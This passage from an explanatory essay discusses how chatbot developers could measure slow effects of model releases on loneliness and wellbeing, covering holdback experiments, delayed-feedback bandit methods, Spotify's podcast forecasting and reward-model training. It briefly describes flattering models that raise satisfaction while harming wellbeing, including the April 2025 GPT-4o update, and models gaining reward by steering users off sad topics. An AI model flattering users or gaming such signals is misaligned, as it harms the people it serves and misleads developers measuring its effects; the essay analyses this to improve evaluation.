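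Suppose everyone starts on version *v*₀, and the developer then releases *v*₁ to *v*₄ in turn. Each release starts a period of six and a half weeks, in which a random half of the participants use the new version and the other half use the one just before it. In the third period, for example, half use *v*₃ and the rest use *v*₂. Each assignment is independent of the earlier ones, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible exposure histories.

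Let *x*₁ be 1 for someone who got the new version at the first release and 0 for someone who didn't, and likewise for the other three. If the effects simply add up, loneliness at week 26 is on average

*Y* = μ + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + β₃*x*₃ + β₄*x*₄

Here μ is the average for people who were one version behind throughout, and each β is the effect of one release. The averages for all 16 histories now depend only on μ and the four βs. With 16,000 participants, each history has about 1,000 people, but each β comes from comparing 8,000 people with the other 8,000, because everyone contributes to all four comparisons.

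The first draw determines people's versions only for the first six and a half weeks, so β₁ measures what is left of its effect nineteen and a half weeks later. A β₁ near zero could mean that *v*₁ was no worse than *v*₀, or that it did harm that had since faded. Comparing β₁ with β₄ therefore doesn't show which release was better. Measuring loneliness at the end of every period would help, but because of carryover, each score can depend on all the draws so far, which makes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 effects to estimate.

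An interaction, in which the effect of one release depends on an earlier one, breaks the assumption itself. Suppose *v*₁ is unusually warm and *v*₂ is cooler, and that people mind the change only if they had got used to the warmth. After two periods, the averages might be:

| First period | Second period | Average loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| *v*₀ | *v*₁ | 40 |
| *v*₀ | *v*₂ | 40 |
| *v*₁ | *v*₁ | 40 |
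| *v*₁ | *v*₂ | 44 |

The second release raised loneliness by 4 points among people who had used *v*₁ but didn't change it among people who had skipped *v*₁. The additive formula would give an effect of 2 points, which is wrong for both groups. It would also understate the effect outside the experiment, where everyone got *v*₁ and then *v*₂. If every combination of releases can interact, the formula needs 15 effects plus the starting average, so it no longer reduces the number of quantities to estimate.

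The developer can reduce this problem by holding back fewer people. If a random tenth miss each release, 73 per cent of participants will reach the fourth release having received every earlier version on time, as ordinary users do. In a study of 16,000, a comparison among only these people could reliably detect an effect of about 0.09 standard deviations. If half were held back each time, the comparison would include only 2,000 people, and the smallest effect it could reliably detect would be about 0.13. Even giving up AI for two weeks reduced loneliness by only 0.10 standard deviations.

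### What a holdback costs

The developer has to keep running the old model. If a new group is drawn at each release, the developer needs two versions at a time and can retire each one after 13 weeks. Keeping one group on the original model for half a year is more of a burden, especially if new features don't work with it.

A more serious problem is that people in the holdback group may miss a safety fix. It would be hard to justify withholding something like GPT-5's update for difficult mental-health conversations for months to measure loneliness. The developer could give the fix to both groups on the same day and record the date. The old version would then change during the study, as Facebook's normal feed did, but the comparison would still show the effect of everything else in the release. Being held back can also be an advantage, as it would have been in April 2025, when a holdback group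 would have avoided the flattering version of GPT-4o.

Some users will switch to other apps. In the Facebook and Instagram experiment, people given the chronological feed spent 36 per cent more time on TikTok and 20 per cent more on YouTube, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). Someone kept on an old ChatGPT model might start using Claude. Researchers should still count that person in their assigned group, because dropping everyone who switched would undo the random assignment. The experiment then measures the effect of being offered the new version, including the effect of any switching. People are more likely to switch if they know they are missing a much-publicised model, so a holdback may work best for updates that keep the old model's name.

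Asking for consent makes the participants less typical. Meta's researchers showed their invitation to 14.6 million Facebook users, and 1.3 per cent agreed. Participants who kept the normal feed spent 73 per cent more time on the platform than the average active user.

Even a well-run holdback can miss effects that pass from one person to another. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomised trials of social media rely on assumptions that may fail when the question is about society as a whole. Cunningham's rough guess is that social media's total effect on polarisation could be 10 or 20 times what Meta's experiments would measure, partly because they changed one person's feed and not their friends'. Chatbots could also affect people other than their users, because loneliness depends on others. If a new version led its users to text their friends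 less, some of those friends would be in the holdback group and would become lonelier too, which would shrink the difference between the groups.

### Who could run one

Meta's study shows that companies can run experiments for three months. A developer that runs an A/B test before a launch could continue it after the release. It is unclear whether any AI developer keeps a randomly chosen group of users on an older model for months and tracks their wellbeing.

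Outside researchers can rarely run these experiments on their own. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), from the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics, explains that experiments on a platform's features generally need the platform's cooperation. A research team could build its own chat app and randomly assign people to two models through the API, but it would be testing that app, not ChatGPT.

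A developer that ran a long holdback would still have to choose its questions well. Tech Policy Press describes an internal Facebook study, larger than the election experiments, that found no effect on wellbeing from big changes to the feed's algorithm. The researchers concluded that they probably couldn't rely on general questions about how people felt, and suggested asking how often people had particular experiences on the platform. For a chatbot, that might mean asking whether, in the past week, someone had stayed up late talking to it or put off calling a friend.

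## Learning from outcomes that arrive after the model is replaced

A holdback group can show how a release affected people, but slow effects still take months to appear. Suppose a developer releases a new version every 12 weeks and measures wellbeing 26 weeks after each release. Version 2 comes out in week 12 and version 3 in week 24. When the results for version 1 arrive in week 26, people are using version 3, and version 4 is in training. The developer can use the results to improve version 4 only if what they show about version 1 also applies to version 4. If the analysis takes more than ten weeks, version 4 will already be out, and the developer will have to wait until version 5 to apply the findings.

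### When late results can't guide a choice

Mathematicians study decisions of this kind as bandit problems, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits." A gambler faces several machines with unknown average payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it. Each round, the gambler can play the machine that has paid best so far or try another in case it is better. Regret is how much less the gambler wins in total than they would have by always playing the best machine. For a chatbot developer, the machines are candidate versions of the model and the payout is users' later wellbeing.

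Vernade, György and Mann (2020), in *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations*, studied what happens when payouts arrive late and the machines also change. A delay of *D* rounds leads to roughly *D* rounds of uninformed play, which happens only once if the machines never change but again after every change if they do. When the machines change abruptly every *D* rounds, each payout is out of date by the time it arrives, so the gambler can never learn anything from it. A developer who releases a new model every 12 weeks but waits 26 weeks for outcomes is in an even worse position.

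This conclusion depends on an old machine providing no information about its replacement, but chatbot versions are more closely related than that. In Facchini's audit, for example, every model favoured founders from elite universities. A late result about version 1 is therefore some evidence about version 4, but a wellbeing score alone doesn't show which features of version 1 produced it or whether version 4 shares them.

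### Forecasting from signals that arrive at once

Vernade and colleagues found that learning becomes possible again if the gambler sees an intermediate signal right after each choice and the average payout that follows each signal stays the same when the machines change. Their example is a book recommendation service, where downloads are known immediately but whether people read the books is known only much later. A book's popularity can change from month to month, but they assume that people who download it are always equally likely to read it.

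For a chatbot, let *p*(*s*|*v*) be the share of version *v*'s users who give signal *s*, and let θ(*s*) be the average outcome among people who gave that signal. The expected outcome for the version is the sum over all signals:

*E*(*v*) = Σ *p*(*s*|*v*) × θ(*s*)

This formula is useful because its two parts can come from different periods. The developer can measure *p* within days of a release, using only the new version. It can estimate θ from everyone whose late outcomes have arrived, including people who used versions since withdrawn.

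Suppose the signal is whether a user says after a week that they are satisfied, and the outcome is a wellbeing score from 0 to 100 after 26 weeks. With earlier versions, satisfied users averaged 60 and dissatisfied users 50. Version A satisfies 60 per cent of its users and version B satisfies 80 per cent. The forecasts are

Version A: 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 50 = 56

Version B: 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = 58

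The developer releases version B and expects a gain of 2 points. That is right if B satisfies more people because it is more useful. But suppose it earns the same 80 per cent by flattering them, and people satisfied by flattery average only 54 after 26 weeks. The true figure is then

Version B: 0.8 × 54 + 0.2 × 50 = 53.2

The forecast was 4.8 points too high, and version A would have been better by 2.8 points. In general, the error is the change in θ for each signal, multiplied by how often the new version produces that signal. A much smaller change would also have made B the wrong choice, because A would have been better if satisfied users of version B averaged below 57.5. The first week's data would not have revealed the problem, because the satisfaction rate was measured correctly.

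### How much the relation can change

Vernade and colleagues tested their method in simulations of 8,000 rounds, with four options, three abrupt changes and delays of up to 1,000 rounds. The method used only the last 800 rounds to estimate how often each option produced each signal, but used all the results so far to estimate the payout after each signal. It had much lower regret than standard methods that ignored the signals.

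They then deliberately broke the assumption by making the signal random in some rounds and having the payout depend directly on the option. In a simple test with two options and no delay, the method still did well when 10 per cent of rounds broke the assumption. At 30 per cent, it failed if those rounds made the other option better (0.56 against 0.52, by the paper's figures), while a standard method that ignored the signals found the right option. Misleading signals can therefore be worse than none when there is time to wait for the outcome. In tests that also included delays and changes, the signals still helped if few rounds broke the assumption, but at 50 per cent none of the methods worked.

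Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed Bandits*, worked out the worst case mathematically. Let *K* be the number of options, *d* the delay, *S* the number of possible signals and *T* the number of rounds. If the relation between signals and outcomes can change arbitrarily, the regret is about

√((*K* + *d*) × *T*)

which is the same as without any signals. If the relation is fixed, the regret is about

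√((*K* + min(*S*, *d*)) × *T*)

Both formulas leave out constants and logarithmic factors. If a developer chooses among three options every week, outcomes arrive after 26 weeks, and there are four possible signals, the second figure is about half the first. With 26 or more signals, the advantage disappears because the developer has to learn the average outcome for each signal. These results hold whether or not the options change how often they produce each signal. A developer can therefore release very different versions and still learn, as long as a given signal keeps the same meaning.

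The relation between satisfaction and wellbeing is unlikely to stay exactly the same across releases or to change arbitrarily. Satisfaction may mean slightly less for wellbeing after each release, and the developer needs to know how much less.

### A working system for podcasts

*Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) deals with a similar delay at the audio streaming company Spotify. Spotify wants to recommend podcasts that people keep listening to, so it counts the days someone returns to a show in the 59 days after first hearing it. The full count takes 60 days, and new shows come out all the time.

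The researchers used each day's listening as a partial result. They learned from 200 older shows how listening in the first days was related to later listening. They used this to estimate the final count for 200 newer shows, and updated the estimates with each day's data. With enough listeners, the first eight days accounted for half the variation between shows, and the first month for 95 per cent.

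The system draws a random plausible value for each show from its current estimate and recommends the show with the highest draw. Estimates for shows with few listeners are uncertain, so their draws are sometimes high enough for the system to recommend them. The system soon stops recommending shows that clearly do badly.

McDonald and colleagues used recorded listening data to compare their method with two alternatives. One waited the full 60 days for results, and the other used only whether people came back the next day. The next-day alternative did about as well as their method for a month, then stopped improving because it had settled on the wrong shows. Their method came close to the performance of a hypothetical system given all 60 days of results immediately.

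A later paper also called *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) includes a simulation that resembles the replacement of chatbots. The simulation had 60 shows available at a time, and each day the oldest left and a new one arrived. A new show therefore left after about 60 days, before its full result came in. Waiting for full results worked no better than using the next-day measure. Using every day's data cut the regret to less than half that of either alternative.

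Spotify also ran a two-month A/B test with hundreds of millions of users on a row of recommended podcasts that the user had not heard before. The comparison system estimated a show's lasting appeal only from people who had discovered it at least 60 days earlier, and gave newer shows a default score. The table shows the change per recommendation shown with the new system.

| Measure | Recently released shows | All shows |
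|---|---|---|
| People who started the show | up nearly 30% | down slightly |
| Days of listening over 60 days | up more than 50% | up 7% |
| Minutes of listening over 60 days | up more than 50% | up more than 10% |

The system in the live test did not deliberately try out shows with uncertain forecasts, so the gains came only from more accurate ones. Spotify later extended the method to all users.

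The first days of a new show were informative only because Zhang and colleagues had complete records of older ones. When they removed what the method had learned from those records, it did about as well as simply waiting 60 days. This is a good reason for a chatbot developer to keep following users of version 1 after replacing it. Their outcomes show which early signals to trust in version 4, even though they come too late to improve version 1.

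### Why a chatbot is harder

In the podcast system, the outcome is the sum of the daily listening records, so a day of listening always adds one to it, whatever the show. Loneliness after six months is not a sum of thumbs-up ratings, and the relationship between the two may change.

McDonald and colleagues describe two assumptions that forecasts need when the outcome is not such a sum, and they advise testing both. Surrogacy means that once the signals are known, it makes no further difference to the outcome which option produced them. The flattering version B breaks this assumption, because satisfied users of B do worse than satisfied users of A. Comparability means that the relation between signals and outcome learned from old data also holds for new data.

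Surrogacy can also fail without flattery. Perhaps satisfied users had higher wellbeing after 26 weeks because cheerful people are easier to satisfy and were doing better from the start. A new version that satisfied more people would then leave their wellbeing unchanged, and the forecast would be wrong even though the correlation in the old data was real. To avoid this, the developer needs experiments that change the signal and follow people long enough to see whether the outcome changes.

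Several early signals in the chatbot trials would have misled a developer. Compared with keeping a journal, chatting with a supportive chatbot improved new students' mood but not their loneliness. Use of Mindsurf fell steeply while its benefits lasted. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the friendlier models lost most of their initial appeal within a month. Repeated loneliness questionnaires would be a better signal than these because they measure the outcome itself at an earlier date, much as Spotify's daily records do.

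Even then, a developer would have far fewer examples to learn from than Spotify's researchers, who learned the relation from 200 shows released within a few months. At one release every 12 weeks, 200 chatbot versions would take 46 years. After two years, a developer would have 26-week results for only seven versions. It may test several variants before each release, so it could add examples by following the users in its A/B tests, but those users may have had a variant for only a week.

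Chatbot users also move to newer versions during the 26 weeks. A listener's 60-day record covers a single show, although its episodes vary. A chatbot user who starts on a release day spends 12 weeks with that version and 14 with its successors, so the relation the developer learns from that person's data partly reflects the later versions.

Spotify measured success by how much people listened and did not test whether the podcasts improved their lives. A chatbot developer that copied the system with days of use as the outcome would learn to keep people talking for months, which could worsen the problem it was trying to solve.

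### What can carry a lesson to the next model

A developer usually keeps several things when it replaces a model, and a late result could change any of them.

| What the developer keeps | How a late result could change it | How the lesson could be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour specification (rules in plain language) | add or rewrite a rule | the new model may not follow it |
| Preference data (judgements of which reply is better) | relabel or drop some comparisons | the replies come from older models |
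| Reward model (a model that scores replies during training) | refit it to predict later wellbeing | it may misjudge new kinds of reply |
| Classifier (a program that labels text) | look for patterns that came before harm | the new model may cause harm in other ways |

A written rule is the easiest to carry over to a new model, because it doesn't depend on the wording of any particular model. The section on isolation and emotional reliance that OpenAI added to its Model Spec in October 2025 applied to every default model that followed. OpenAI added it seven months after its trial with MIT found that heavier users ended the month more dependent on ChatGPT. A study of one old model could provide this kind of lesson, though the timing doesn't show that the trial led to the new section. A rule is also imprecise. "Do not encourage dependence" doesn't specify how warm a reply can be, and late outcomes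 might help to answer that.

Preference data is more precise but harder to connect to a late outcome, because a preference is about a single reply and a wellbeing score at 26 weeks reflects everything that happened in half a year. Someone who gets 20 replies a day will have read about 3,600 of them by then. If they have become lonelier, the score does not show which replies caused it, or whether any did. The developer could look for patterns across many users, such as more loneliness among people whose chatbot rarely mentioned their friends. But the chatbot may have rarely mentioned friends because those people had few.

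A reward model is riskier because training relies on its scores without anyone checking each one. Suppose a developer fits a reward model to old conversations and users' later wellbeing. The old chatbot's warm replies often suggested calling a friend, and only the suggestion helped. Because the two usually occurred together, the reward model might learn to reward warmth instead. A new chatbot that is warm but never mentions friends would then score highly without helping anyone.

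The reward model may also have to score replies unlike any it was fitted to. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, attachment was highest with a moderately friendly model and lower with a very friendly one. A reward model fitted only to versions less friendly than the moderate one would predict that attachment always rises with friendliness, which would be wrong for versions friendlier than the moderate one. Training makes such errors more likely to matter because it pushes the new model towards the highest-scoring replies, including those that the reward model overrates.

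As a safeguard, the developer can have people judge a sample of the new version's conversations and compare their judgements with the reward model's scores. This would catch replies whose scores are obviously too high, but not harms that people can't recognise in the text. To detect those, the developer has to wait for outcomes.

### Using late outcomes to check the forecast

A developer could publish, or at least record, a forecast on the day of each release, such as "wellbeing will be 2 points higher after 26 weeks than with the previous version". The results will arrive too late to reverse the release, but the developer can use them to check whether the signals behind the forecast predicted wellbeing. If the forecast was wrong, the developer should give those signals less weight when choosing the next version, or stop using them.

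The check needs a holdback group that stays on the previous version. In the example above, the forecast was off by 4.8 points. If wellbeing scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, reliably detecting an error that large would take about 270 people in each group. Detecting an error of 0.1 standard deviations, the size of the effect on loneliness in the withdrawal experiment, would take about 1,570 in each group. These figures assume that people stay on their assigned version for the full 26 weeks and answer the final questionnaire.

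A few successful forecasts would not prove that the next will succeed, but they would be most reassuring if the versions had differed a lot in warmth, flattery and length of reply, because the relation behind the forecasts would then have held across a range of behaviours. If a developer's past versions were all similar, they would reveal very little about a new one that was much more flattering.

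### Two proposals to train on long-term effects

Two position papers from 2026, written mostly by researchers at Google, argue that developers should use long-term evidence when they train models. Remi Denton and Roma Patel co-wrote both, so the papers are not independent support for the idea.

*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls for ways to measure changes in people who use chatbots, records of conversations over long periods, and training methods that use both. It proposes turning the measurements into limits on what a model may do, or into rewards during training. It also calls for systems that detect problems during use. For example, a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation may just be exploring the subject, but one mention a week for ten weeks may be a sign of something more serious. If such a pattern crossed a threshold,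 the product could immediately change the model's instructions or add a safeguard.

Detecting problems during use avoids much of the delay, because it can help people while they are still using the product, whichever version they started with. But Mitchell and colleagues concede that estimates of someone's state of mind based on their messages are only weak approximations, and that a person who doesn't mention a problem may still have it. They also warn about the loss of privacy. If developers trained on such estimates, a model could improve its score by steering people away from sad subjects, which would change what they write without making them feel better.

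The main text discusses how users' goals and circumstances change over time, but not what happens when the model is replaced. If a new version asked more personal questions, more users would mention depressive thoughts, and the proposed detector might show a sudden apparent decline in mental health on release day. A version that kept conversations practical could produce an apparent improvement. The developer would have to recheck the threshold after each release, preferably by comparing new users with a holdback group over the same weeks.

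In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) use the term "alignment myopia" for training that relies on what people prefer in the moment and neglects the consequences. They review possible long-term costs to thinking skills, relationships, emotions and sense of self. They point out that evidence about such costs usually arrives after a model has been developed and rarely influences training goals, data or tests. They say this is because long-term studies are hard to run on a large scale and many other things in people's lives affect the results. The main text does not mention that the model may already have been replaced by then, which would be a problem even if the studies were large and the causes clear.

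They also criticise how recommendation systems came to define long-term value. Many companies moved from counting clicks to measuring whether people kept coming back, which can still reward addictive products. That criticism applies to the outcome Spotify's system forecasts, but not to its forecasting method, which could work with a better outcome if the company could measure one.

Neither paper involved training a model on long-term outcomes or testing whether doing so would help. After releasing a flattering model update in April 2025, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is not the same as wellbeing.

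Denton and colleagues say developers should state whose welfare they are trying to improve and over what period. Frequent releases may tempt developers to choose a short period. A developer with a 12-week release interval can get four-week results in time to change the current version, but can use 26-week results only to improve later versions. If it trains on whichever outcomes arrive in time, it will favour versions that do well in the first month, even if they do harm by the sixth month.
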